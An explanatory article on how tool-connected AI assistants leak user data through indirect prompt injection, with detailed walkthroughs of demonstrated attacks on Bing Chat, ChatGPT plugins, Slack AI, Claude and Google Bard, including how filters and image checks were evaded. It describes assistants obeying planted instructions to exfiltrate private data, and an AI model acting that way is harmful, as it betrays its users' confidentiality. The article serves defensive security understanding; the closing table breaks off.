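# Data leaks caused by combining tools in deployed AI assistants

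## How an assistant with tools reads, acts and displays answers

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a statistical system that continues a text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini (formerly Bard) and Microsoft 365 Copilot are well-known examples. The earliest assistants could only converse. From 2023 on, their makers connected them to mailboxes, file stores, calendars, company databases and the open web, so that users could assign them tasks as well as ask questions. Each connection is a tool, meaning any component that lets the assistant read from another system or act on it.

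Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can plant a few sentences in something a connected assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, and that the assistant may then send its user's private data to the outsider. This unauthorized transfer of data is called exfiltration. It can happen even when every tool works as its designers intended. It is possible because one assistant has access to outside text, private data and a way to send data out, a combination that the programmer and writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

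### One request, from typing to display

When a user types "summarize my new mail", the model cannot access the mailbox directly. An application, ordinary software written by the assistant's maker, connects the two. The application first assembles one long text. It starts with the maker's instructions and a description of the available tools, followed by the conversation so far and then the user's request. This text goes into the context window, which holds all the text the model can use when it produces an answer or an action.

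Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a mock assistant of this kind before the commercial ones appeared, and its design is still a fair guide to how they work. An initial prompt described the tools and instructed the model to check whether a request needed any of them. The tools were web search, a viewer for the page the user had open, a fetcher for web addresses, a reader and sender of email, an address book and a small memory. The descriptions and some direct instructions were enough to make this work with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

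So before writing a summary, the model outputs a short piece of text, in an agreed format, that names the mail tool and the operation to perform. Programmers call this text a tool call. The application detects it and carries out the operation. It logs in to the mail server with permissions that the user granted earlier, fetches, for example, three new messages, and pastes their text into the context window after the request. Fetching outside text for the model is called retrieval. Some assistants retrieve through a tool call, as here. Others search first, using the user's question, and then give the model the question and the results together.

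The model now runs again on the longer text. It may write the summary or another tool call, perhaps to look up a sender in the address book or to send a reply. The cycle of output, action and new text continues until the model produces something meant for the user. The application passes that to the chat window, which displays it as formatted text, a step that can also send data to a stranger.

### Instructions and data in one stream

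One of the three messages might come from a stranger and contain, below a polite greeting, a paragraph of instructions addressed to the assistant. The user wants the paragraph summarized, but the model may follow the instructions instead.

Nothing in how a language model processes text prevents it from following instructions in a stranger's email. By the time the model runs, the maker's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's text form one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which the model processes text. The application can label the email as data, but the labels are tokens too. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that inside the model there is only ever a "next token".

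David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, where the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction in the data, and they can mark the data more clearly. David C thinks such measures are worth having, but they only lower the odds of an attack and don't fully separate instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. His argument is based on how current models work,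 and a different kind of model could in principle avoid the problem.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, people thought of the attackers as users who typed instructions into a chatbot to override its maker's rules. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that someone else plants in content an assistant reads, and that the model then follows as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it for interview, without ever using the software directly.

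An attacker can deliver such a text by putting it on a web page and waiting for a search to find it, or by sending it in an email. A user can also bring it in by copying a passage from a website and pasting it into the chat. The text can be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues tried the web-page method on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Bing Chat followed them and usually kept doing so for the rest of the session. Microsoft's filter, which ended a conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, did not stop the same prompts when they arrived through a page.

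The planted text could give the model a goal instead of a script. In one test, the goal was to get the user's real name without arousing suspicion. After a question about the weather, Bing Chat started asking about the user's plans and work. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address.

In the test closest to the mail example, an incoming message caused the mock assistant's model to read the address book and forward the message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it and do the same. Each step was the kind of tool call needed to write a summary or a reply.

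These tests were proofs of concept, using mock tools that returned prepared content and could not contact any real system. They show that the attack can work but provide little evidence of how often it would. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, followed instructions planted in a code comment in small examples, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

### How an answer on the screen can send data out

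Data can leak through a web address, though less obviously than through a forwarded email. After the server name and page path, an address can include a question mark followed by a query string. MDN's *URI query*, a reference page for web developers, describes this string as parameters for the server to process, often in pairs such as `city=Oslo&day=friday`. An online shop uses it to receive a customer's search terms, but the values can be anything. If the query string contains a password, any program that requests the address sends the password to the server, which can log it even if it returns only an error.

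Assistants commonly format their answers in markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to indicate formatting. Under CommonMark, a specification of markdown, a phrase in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets becomes a link. With an exclamation mark in front, the same characters become an image. The chat window converts both into HTML, the language of web pages. The link then displays only its phrase, and the address, including anything in its query string, is hidden unless the user hovers over the link.

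That exclamation mark changes when the browser requests the address. The browser requests a link's address only when the user clicks the link, but it requests an image's address as soon as the answer appears, because it has to fetch the image to display it.

Researchers have shown that both links and images can leak data. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor described an attack using a link in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a report on the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack. The user saw what looked like an error message with a link to log in again, and the secret leaked only if the user clicked it. *Bing Chat*, a 2023 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described an attack using an image. Text on a web page, which anyone might place there through a comment or an advertisement, caused Bing Chat to include an image in its answer.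 The image's address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. The browser sent this data to the researcher's server when it requested the image. ChatGPT had the same weakness at the time.

An attack is called zero-click if the victim does not have to click or open anything the attacker sent. The user normally still does something, such as asking for a summary of new mail, which causes the assistant to read the stranger's message. If the planted paragraph in that message then makes the assistant display an image, the data can leak before the summary is on the screen. The Bing Chat case fits the term less well, because the image loaded without a click but the user had to visit the page and start chatting there.

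A website can send a content security policy with a page, listing the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the body that sets web standards, includes a separate rule for images. The browser checks each image's address against the list before it sends anything. If the server is not on the list, the browser blocks the request, so the query string is not sent. Microsoft reported a fix for Bing Chat on 15 June 2023, and as far as Embrace The Red could tell, part of it was a policy that allowed images only from a few trusted Bing domains.

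W3C points out that such a policy protects against exfiltration only as well as its most permissive rule. If a site forbids everything by default but has a wildcard for images, data can still go to any server. Approving a domain generally approves every address on it, so data can leak if an attacker can read what arrives there. The image rule does not apply to links that the user clicks. A browser policy also does not help when the assistant's own server fetches an address, as the fetching tool in the mock assistant would, because that request never passes through the user's browser. W3C describes the mechanism as defence in depth and advises against treating it as the first line of defence.

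### From plugins to MCP servers

Companies have used several names for the parts that connect an assistant to other systems, roughly one after another. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in 2023. An outside developer described a web service in a form the model could use, and ChatGPT could then call it during a conversation. Later that year, Google used the name extensions for links between Bard and its own products, including Gmail and Google Drive. The term connectors came into use for standing links to work systems. The user logs in to a mailbox or file store once, and the assistant can search it from then on.

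These were mostly arrangements between one assistant and one service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools. The assistant's application requests a list of them, puts their descriptions into the context window and passes the model's tool calls to the server. Any assistant that supports the protocol can use any server that follows it. This saves a great deal of programming, and it also lets users decide which tools to combine. A user can attach servers for code, a database and web pages, each from a different maker, and quite possibly nobody has examined what the three can do together.

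A tool usually acts with the user's own access rights, so a mail tool can read only the mail that its user can read. This prevents an employee from using the assistant to open a colleague's private files, but it does not protect against planted instructions. In the Slack case, the assistant searched private messages that the user was allowed to see and public messages open to every member of the workspace. Both searches followed the access rules, but their results went into the same context window. PromptArmor showed that the assistant could then follow an instruction in a public message about what to do with a private one.

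Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and so advises that designers should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. On that view, the mail assistant is only as safe as its most dangerous tool. If it can only read mail, a stranger's message can spoil the summary, but if it can also send mail, the same message might make it send the mailbox's contents to the attacker.

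### Vulnerability, demonstration and theft

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. It may be a programming error or an unsafe combination of parts that are each sound on their own. In a demonstration, a researcher uses the weakness to prove that it is real, normally with accounts, data and a receiving server that the researcher controls. In a theft, an attacker takes a victim's data without the victim's consent.

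A researcher demonstrated the Bing Chat leak by sending a secret from his own test page to his server. He reported the vulnerability to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and it stayed open for about ten more weeks, during which somebody else could have found it. The post mentions no victim, but a victim may not have noticed the leak, because users have little reason to notice their browser fetching an extra image. PromptArmor found something similar in Slack, where the assistant's answer cited the user's private channel as its source but not the public channel that held the attacker's message.

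Companies, journalists and researchers use the word "incident" for all three. Greshake and colleagues also use it for cases with no attacker, such as Bing Chat giving hostile replies after reading ordinary web pages. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about an "incident" with an AI assistant whether anyone lost data.

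## Three roles that make a leak, and a test for its root cause

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, posted on 16 June 2025, Willison (2025) told users never to let one assistant combine the abilities to read outside text, see private data and send data out. He had used the phrase "lethal trifecta" three weeks earlier in a note on GitHub's MCP server, which has all three abilities by itself. The server for the database service Supabase does too.

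### What counts as each role

Each ability is a role that a tool can fill, and one tool can fill several.

Untrusted input is content that someone other than the user or the operator could have written. A mailbox counts even when every message in it is harmless, because anyone can send mail to it. Private data is data that the assistant can read and the attacker cannot, so what counts as private depends on the attacker. For example, a sales forecast open to the whole company is private if the attacker is an outsider, but not if the attacker is an employee.

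An exit channel is any action or display that carries data to a place the attacker can read. Willison mentions calls to outside services, images that load and links that a user might click, and he thinks the possibilities are almost limitless. Some exits look safe, like the one in an attack by PromptArmor that Willison described in January 2026. The target was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, which by default could send data only to a short list of domains that included Anthropic's own domain for developers. The planted instructions included the attacker's access key for the service at that domain, so the assistant uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there.

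Browser developers had a similar rule before assistants existed. Since 2019 the security guidelines for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, have told programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that has all three. Usually nobody does a similar review when a user connects a third tool to an assistant.

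### Three more conditions for a leak

An assistant with all three roles leaks only if the model reads the planted text while it can still use an exit. A web page it reads after sending a report cannot affect that report. But a model that works in a cycle of tool calls can usually make another call after reading, so the order protects the user only if the application enforces it, for example by removing the sending tools once outside text enters the context window. The private data can enter before or after the planted text, because the planted text can contain instructions to fetch it.

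The private data must also be able to reach the exit. A tool that fetches web pages is an easy exit if the model can write any address. For this reason, Anthropic restricted the fetching tool in its Claude chat assistant so that Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned. An instruction to add the user's recent answers to an attacker's address and visit the result would fail, because Claude would have composed that address itself.

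Finally, the model must comply, and some models do so much more often than others. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence in *ChainCaps* by running five models on 56 attack tasks, three times each. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded in 25% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% with the older Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers designed the tasks as stress tests, so these rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

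Newer systems may do much better. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in "auto mode", where software, rather than the user, decides whether to allow an action. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, tried 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he did not expect auto mode to stop, in which the instructions for testing a software package tell the assistant to first run a helper program that steals the data.

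Zero successes in 720 attempts also does not rule out a low success rate, which matters because an attacker can keep trying. Even if the attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and they were not independent, because they were repeated tries at 72 scenarios.

### Three tools, none of which has all three roles

Suppose a user connects three tools to an assistant. A web reader fetches pages, so it supplies untrusted input. It is also an exit, because it can request an address that contains data. A mailbox reader supplies untrusted input and private data but cannot send mail. A calendar writer is an exit because it creates events and invites guests, but it cannot read anything. The chat window displays only plain text, so no image can carry data out.

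An attack using the web reader and the mailbox reader could begin when the user asks for a comparison of hotels. One hotel's page contains a paragraph telling the assistant to find the latest password-reset message. The model calls the mailbox reader, copies the reset code into a URL on the attacker's server and uses the web reader to fetch that URL, and the server records the code.

With the mailbox reader and the calendar writer, the attacker plants instructions in an email. The model follows them by copying another message into an event's description and inviting the attacker, and the calendar service delivers the invitation. With the web reader and the calendar writer, the model can also follow a stranger's instructions, but neither tool gives the attacker anything private from the mailbox.

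The conversation is private data too, though the example has so far treated only the mail that way. The user may have typed in a salary or a medical symptom, and some assistants keep memories of earlier conversations. The web reader can therefore cause a leak without any other tool, because it can both bring in the planted text and send out whatever the user has told the assistant.

| Tools connected | Roles filled by the tools | Can mail leak? | Can the conversation leak? |
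|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Untrusted input, exit | No | Yes |
| Mailbox reader | Untrusted input, private data | No | No |
| Calendar writer | Exit | No | No |
| Web reader and mailbox reader | All three | Yes | Yes |
| Mailbox reader and calendar writer | All three | Yes | Yes |
| Web reader and calendar writer | Untrusted input, exit | No | Yes |

Willison reported in July 2026 that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had demonstrated the web-reader case on Claude. Claude had memories of its user and access to the restricted fetching tool. Paul found that the restriction still let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site that showed Claude a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to a page with more such links. On the site, he included instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Claude never had to compose an address,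 because each link it followed revealed the next letter to the server. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

### Why checking each tool is not enough

We can write the example as sets, with *U* for untrusted input, *P* for private data and *E* for an exit. If we again leave the conversation aside, the web reader is {*U*, *E*} and the mailbox reader is {*U*, *P*}. Neither set contains all three roles, but their union is {*U*, *P*, *E*}.

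*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves in general that capabilities that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. It represents a system as a collection of rules, each of which produces a new capability only when everything it requires is present. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules repeatedly, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof consists of one example, in which two capabilities jointly produce a forbidden one. Each is safe alone because the rule requires both, but together they are unsafe.

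Spera works for a software company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his methods, so he has an interest in the result being seen as important. He acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The proof is short enough for readers to check. He also gives some evidence that such joint requirements are common, having found them in 42.6% of the multi-tool task records he examined from two public benchmarks. That figure measures how tools depend on each other in normal tasks, not how often data leaks.

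In Spera's model, the converse does hold, so every part of a safe set is safe. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) reaches the same result for "skills", bundles of capabilities that an assistant can combine. It concludes that a reviewer who examines each skill separately never sees the arrangements that exist only when two skills are together. Reviewing the individual skills more carefully would not help with those.

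A list of approved tools does not solve the problem either, even if the people who write it consider combinations. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof of this for groups of AI agents (systems that act on their own through tools), and the same reasoning applies to the tools themselves. The example could also include a notes reader, which opens private notes that only the user can write. The notes reader and the calendar writer are safe together because neither brings in untrusted input. The web reader and the calendar writer cannot leak the notes. A list that permits both pairs must include all three tools, so it also permits the notes reader with the web reader, and that pair can leak.

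Checking access permissions misses the same thing. In an example from Jiang and colleagues that involves no attacker, an assistant preparing a summary for managers reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The user has authorized each of the four steps, but the email now contains salary data that should have stayed inside the company. The same steps would have been harmless if the spreadsheet had been public.

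Safety in these cases depends on the paths that data can take between tools. Counting roles is a quick way to find dangerous paths, but it can overstate the danger. For example, if the application opened a fresh context window for each tool and carried nothing across, the mailbox reader and the web reader could both be connected without a path between them.

### The removal test

The removal test is a simple way to start looking for a leak's root cause. It involves taking away one component at a time and asking whether the leak would still have happened.

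In the hotel attack, removing any one of the web reader, the mailbox reader and the planted paragraph would have prevented the leak. The leak also would not have happened if the model had ignored the paragraph or if the user had asked about something else. At least five things pass the test, so it does not single out one of them as the root cause.

Philosophers have met this problem in ordinary talk about causes. Ennis (2022), in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*, quotes J. L. Mackie's view that a cause is prior to its effect and "necessary in the circumstances" for it, which is close to the removal test. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists the difficulties Mackie saw, including how to tell causes from background conditions.

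Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives a more detailed analysis using the example of a house fire that experts say was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient, since there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby. It was not necessary for a fire either, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an *inus* condition, which is an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient.

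In symbols, the effect occurs exactly when (*AX* or *Y*) holds, where neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. In the hotel attack, *A* could be the web reader and *X* everything else the attack needed, including the mailbox reader, the planted paragraph and the model's compliance. *Y* covers all the other ways mail could leak, such as a planted email followed by a calendar invitation. The mailbox reader could equally be *A*.

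Mackie's account helps with the choice because it shows that different questions about the same leak can have different correct answers. He points out that a causal question always has a background, which he calls the causal field, and that a feature shared by every case in the field cannot be the cause within it. If the question is why an assistant leaked on Tuesday and not on Monday, the answer is the attacker's planted page, because the tools were the same on both days. If the question is why this assistant leaked when another read the same page without harm, the answer may be the mailbox reader its designer included.

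He also distinguishes factors that belong to one sufficient set from factors that belong to every such set. People can catch yellow fever in more than one way, but every way includes the virus. The virus alone is not sufficient, because some people are immune. Similarly, removing some components of a leak stops only the attack in question, while removing others stops every variant.

Suppose all three tools are connected and only mail counts as private. Two pairs of tools can leak it: the web reader with the mailbox reader, and the mailbox reader with the calendar writer. Spera calls each pair a minimal unsafe set because removing either tool makes it safe. Removing the web reader stops the hotel attack, but mail can still leak through the calendar. The mailbox reader is the only tool in both pairs, so it is the only one whose removal stops every variant.

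If the conversation counts as well, the minimal unsafe sets are the web reader alone, and the mailbox reader with the calendar writer. No tool belongs to both, so if a report names a single tool as the root cause and the designer removes only that tool, a route stays open. The designer has to remove the web reader and either the mailbox reader or the calendar writer.

A designer can also apply the test to a whole role. Every leak that works through planted text needs untrusted input, private data and an exit, so completely removing any one of them stops all such leaks, and the designer can choose whichever is most practical to remove. A mail assistant is useless without mail, and one that reads only trusted mail is hard to build. Willison considers exits the easiest role to restrict without losing much usefulness, and he notes that vendors have usually fixed reported leaks by closing the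 exit. Restricting exits also helps against leaks like the salary example, which needed private data and an exit but no planted text. The model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads is also present in every leak by planted text, so it is a competing candidate for the root cause.

Removing one component at a time can mislead an investigator when two components can do the same job in an attack. Mackie considers a case where two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither seems necessary. An attacker could similarly plant text that instructs the model to send a reset code both in a web address and in a calendar invitation. Removing only the web reader's ability to send data, or only the calendar writer, would not stop the leak, so the test would wrongly rule out both. The investigator has to remove both together to see that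 the attack needed one of them.

### How a confused deputy differs

The idea of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The case involved no AI and no leak. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

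Hardy says that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. This is the composition problem again, because the feature and the permission were each harmless on their own. But nobody obtained private data. The company lost its billing records because the compiler held one authority from its user and another from the company, and had no way to specify which it was using.

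The confused deputy problem is therefore about whose authority a program uses, while the three-part combination is about how data can get out, and either can occur without the other. If a stranger's email makes an assistant fill its user's calendar with false appointments, the assistant is a confused deputy, but no data leaves. In the salary example, data leaves, but the assistant is using the user's authority for the user's own request.

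*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted parties can influence. A data leak is a failure of confidentiality, which concerns who can learn a secret. The hotel attack involves both, because a stranger influences the assistant's actions and learns a secret.

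The difference also affects the remedy. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant access to it. The user would hand the compiler a token for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own token for the statistics. This works because the programmer knows which part of the code serves the user and which serves the company. A language model does not separate the user's text from a stranger's in this way. Separate tokens for the mailbox and the calendar would not help if the model could use both while following a stranger's instructions.

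To limit the damage, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening a stranger's email, the assistant could not search the mailbox or write to the calendar, because the stranger has no right to do either.

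## Images that carry data out: ChatGPT plugins and Google Bard

An assistant can leak a conversation even when its user hasn't connected anything to it, because the chat window itself can send data out. The software engineer Roman Samoilenko described such a leak in the spring of 2023 in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. At the time, ChatGPT could display images from any server. OpenAI was still fixing variants of the problem three years later.

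### Text added to the clipboard

The attack Samoilenko found in late March 2023 starts on a website the attacker controls. When a visitor copies a paragraph, a script on the page adds a few sentences to the clipboard. The visitor then pastes everything into ChatGPT, probably without rereading it. The added sentences are instructions for the model to end its answer with an image whose address contains something from the conversation. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the answer looks normal, but the browser requests it from the attacker's server, which records the address.

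In one test, Samoilenko asked ChatGPT to fix a short login function, and his server received the repaired code with the password still in it. In another, the planted text included an instruction to add an image to every later answer. He then asked about the world's tallest building and the first president of the United States, and the server received both questions. A single paste could therefore expose whatever the user typed afterwards in the same conversation.

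The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers vary, so the same text could work once and fail the next time. Success also depended on the topic of the conversation and the position of the planted sentences. Samoilenko found it easy to extract the user's earlier prompts or code, but very difficult to extract passwords or API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to a service) by asking for them. If ChatGPT was running slowly, the user might notice something odd as the answer appeared.

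He wrote that the attack exploited no vulnerability and only combined a set of tricks. The clipboard, the formatting and the browser all worked as intended. He agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from answering with images. The pasted text was untrusted input, the conversation was private data, and the chat window was the exit, so all three roles were present in a chatbot with no plugins. The attacker's main difficulty was that the user had to copy the text and paste it into ChatGPT.

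### How plugins made the attack remote

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, independently found the same weakness a few days later. He reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, one day after reporting the Bing Chat leak to Microsoft, and pointed out that plugins would let an attacker exploit it remotely. According to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

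Rehberger demonstrated the remote version with WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages for ChatGPT. The user typed a made-up secret into the conversation, then had ChatGPT open a page through WebPilot. The page's text, which entered the context window, contained instructions to summarize the conversation, encode the summary for use in a web address, and put it in the address of an image. When ChatGPT displayed the image, the user's browser sent the summary, including the secret, to Rehberger's server.

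With WebPilot, the user no longer had to copy or paste anything, only to ask for a page, which is the plugin's normal use. The plugin passed the page's text directly to the model, so the user had no chance to notice the extra sentences. As in the Bing Chat leak, the instructions could be in a comment on someone else's page. Rehberger had already planted instructions in a YouTube video's transcript, which another plugin could fetch.

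In a related demonstration, Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page containing text that made it search for flights with the travel company Expedia's plugin, although the user had not asked for any. The search did little harm, but it showed that text fetched by one plugin could make the model call another. He called this "cross plugin request forgery", after cross-site request forgery, another confused deputy attack, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands the visitor never chose.

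In May 2023 he replaced Expedia with Zapier, a plugin through which ChatGPT could read the user's email and act in many other services. This was the hotel attack from the earlier example, carried out on a real product. WebPilot fetched a page with planted instructions. ChatGPT then used Zapier to find the latest email, summarized it in 20 words, and added the summary to an address on the attacker's server. The data left when ChatGPT called WebPilot again to open that address, without any image. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins.

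Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* warns that this kind of fix must verify that the confirmation comes from the user, because planted text could also instruct ChatGPT to follow a confirmation link that appeared in the chat.

Another plugin, Chat with Code, could leak data without sending it anywhere. A web page made ChatGPT use the plugin to switch the user's GitHub repositories, the online folders where programmers keep their code, from private to public, so anyone could read the code. Rehberger (2024) recounts in *Trust No AI* that OpenAI removed the plugin and later ended plugins altogether. Their replacement, called actions, lets developers mark an operation as needing the user's confirmation.

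### Sending a whole conversation

A long conversation is awkward to send in a web address. In September 2023, Rehberger got around this by combining images with plugins that create documents, diagrams or videos. These plugins store what they create on a website and give the user a link. An attacker could make ChatGPT put the whole conversation into a document, but would not know where the document was.

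Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* describes planted text that told ChatGPT to record the conversation with any suitable plugin and then put the resulting link into an image's address. The image request had to carry only the link, which the attacker could open later. In one test, a plugin produced a video with the conversation in its subtitles. The same planted text worked with several plugins because the model chose a suitable one from those the user had enabled.

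An attacker could leak the entire conversation by using the document plugin to store the text and an image to send out the document's link. The attacker couldn't read the document without the link, and images were poorly suited to sending much text directly. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of the post on 23 September and received only an automated response.

### OpenAI's check on images

According to a slide from Rehberger's talk *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions* (Embrace the Red), as of September 2023 Microsoft had fixed the image leak in Bing Chat and its Azure AI service, and Anthropic had fixed it in Claude. The slide lists ChatGPT as "won't fix".

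OpenAI began to act in December, more than eight months after Rehberger's report. The day before he noticed the change, Rehberger had demonstrated the leak live on a volunteer and received details of their conversation on his server. Neither he nor Samoilenko described an actual theft of data. But a thief would have had little to work out, because both had published the method by then and Samoilenko had set up a website where people could generate a planted text and test it on themselves.

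To prevent these leaks, OpenAI had the ChatGPT web page send each image's address to an OpenAI server before displaying the image. If the server replied that the address was unsafe, the page did not display the image, so the browser never contacted the attacker's server. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the measure but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside domains. OpenAI had not published its criteria for safe addresses, and outsiders could not read them in the browser the way they can read a content security policy.

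The check still let some data through. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. The check accepted the address for *a* but rejected the one for *d*, for no visible reason. He used addresses that passed to send the word "hi", one letter per image. This was slow, and OpenAI could have noticed it in its records, but a short code could leak the same way. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he suggested limiting the number of images in an answer.

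A larger gap was that the web page had to request the check, so OpenAI needed to build it separately into every other version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app did not have it in December 2023, and neither did the macOS app, which OpenAI released in 2024.

By then ChatGPT could also store information about its user across conversations. Rehberger showed that planted text could save an instruction in this memory that made ChatGPT keep sending him the user's new conversations through invisible images. The leak would continue until the user found and deleted the memory or OpenAI blocked the images from carrying data out, whereas Samoilenko's planted text had lasted for one conversation.

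### Bard and the shared document

Google had a content security policy in place when it released extensions connecting Bard to users' accounts on 19 September 2023. Pinsky (2023) announced in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* that Bard could find information in Gmail, Docs, Drive, YouTube, Maps, and Google's flight and hotel searches. Rehberger reported a leak to Google the same day. He had worked out ideas for it with Joseph Thacker and with Kai Greshake, who had tested similar attacks on Bing Chat.

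He first pointed Bard at old YouTube videos in which he had planted instructions, and Bard followed them. Instructions in Google Docs also worked, and Docs were more useful to an attacker because anyone can share a document with a stranger without asking. Bard also displayed images, but the browser blocked one he tried to load from his own server because Google's policy allowed images only from a short list of domains.

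Most of the domains on the list belonged to Google, and the policy allowed every address under them. That included Google Apps Script, which lets anyone write small programs that work with Google documents and give them web addresses on a Google domain. Rehberger wrote one that copied the query string of its address into his own Google Doc. At first Google seemed to require visitors to log in before running such a program, but he found a setting that removed this requirement.

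The complete chain, as Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes it, worked like this:

1. The attacker writes a Google Doc that contains instructions for Bard and shares it with the user.
2. The user, who has already been chatting with Bard, brings the document into the conversation.
3. The model follows the instructions and outputs an image whose address contains the first 20 words of the conversation.
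4. The user's browser compares the address with the policy, finds an allowed Google domain and requests the image.
5. The attacker's Apps Script program receives the request and writes the 20 words into a document that the attacker can read.

Bard required a more elaborate prompt than the other chatbots. The planted text was written as if it came from the legal department, and it included several worked examples of how to put words into the image's address. Rehberger needed ten tries to get the text right.

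In this demonstration, the Docs extension supplied the untrusted input, and the 20 words came from what the user had typed in the conversation, not from the user's mail or files. A second team showed that a similar route could leak email. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) describes how he and Justin Gardner started testing the extensions within about 20 minutes of the announcement, while taking part in a Google competition to find flaws in its AI products.

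They ran into the same policy and printed its list of image sources, which had eight domains, seven of them with a wildcard for every subdomain. One was googleusercontent.com, where Google's cloud customers can run their own web servers. Gardner set one up, but Bard refused to answer whenever the image would have that address, so some filter was evidently examining the text as well. The two researchers got past the filter by using a redirect on Google's main website and disguising part of the final address. The browser then sent the text of the latest email in the inbox to their server. Google paid them a $20,000 bounty.

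Carta published an instruction to type into Bard, which showed that Bard could fetch mail and send it out through an image. This did not by itself prove that a stranger could steal mail, but Rehberger had used a document to show that a stranger could supply the instructions. Together, the two demonstrations make it very plausible that an attacker could steal mail using a shared document, although neither team published a test of that combination.

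On 19 October, a month after his report, Rehberger asked Google about its progress because he wanted to present the attack at a conference. Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem, but he could not tell how. The content security policy had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that Google had added a filter against putting data into image addresses. Such a filter might stop his text but miss a variation, as the earlier one had missed a disguised address. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, also wanted to know how well the fix would hold up against variations.

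### Removing one part at a time

The removal test has different results for these attacks, even though all of them could end with an image. In the table, only the conversation counts as private data, and the results show whether it could still leak.

| What is removed | Pasted text in ChatGPT | Page fetched by WebPilot | Document shared with a Bard user |
|---|---|---|---|
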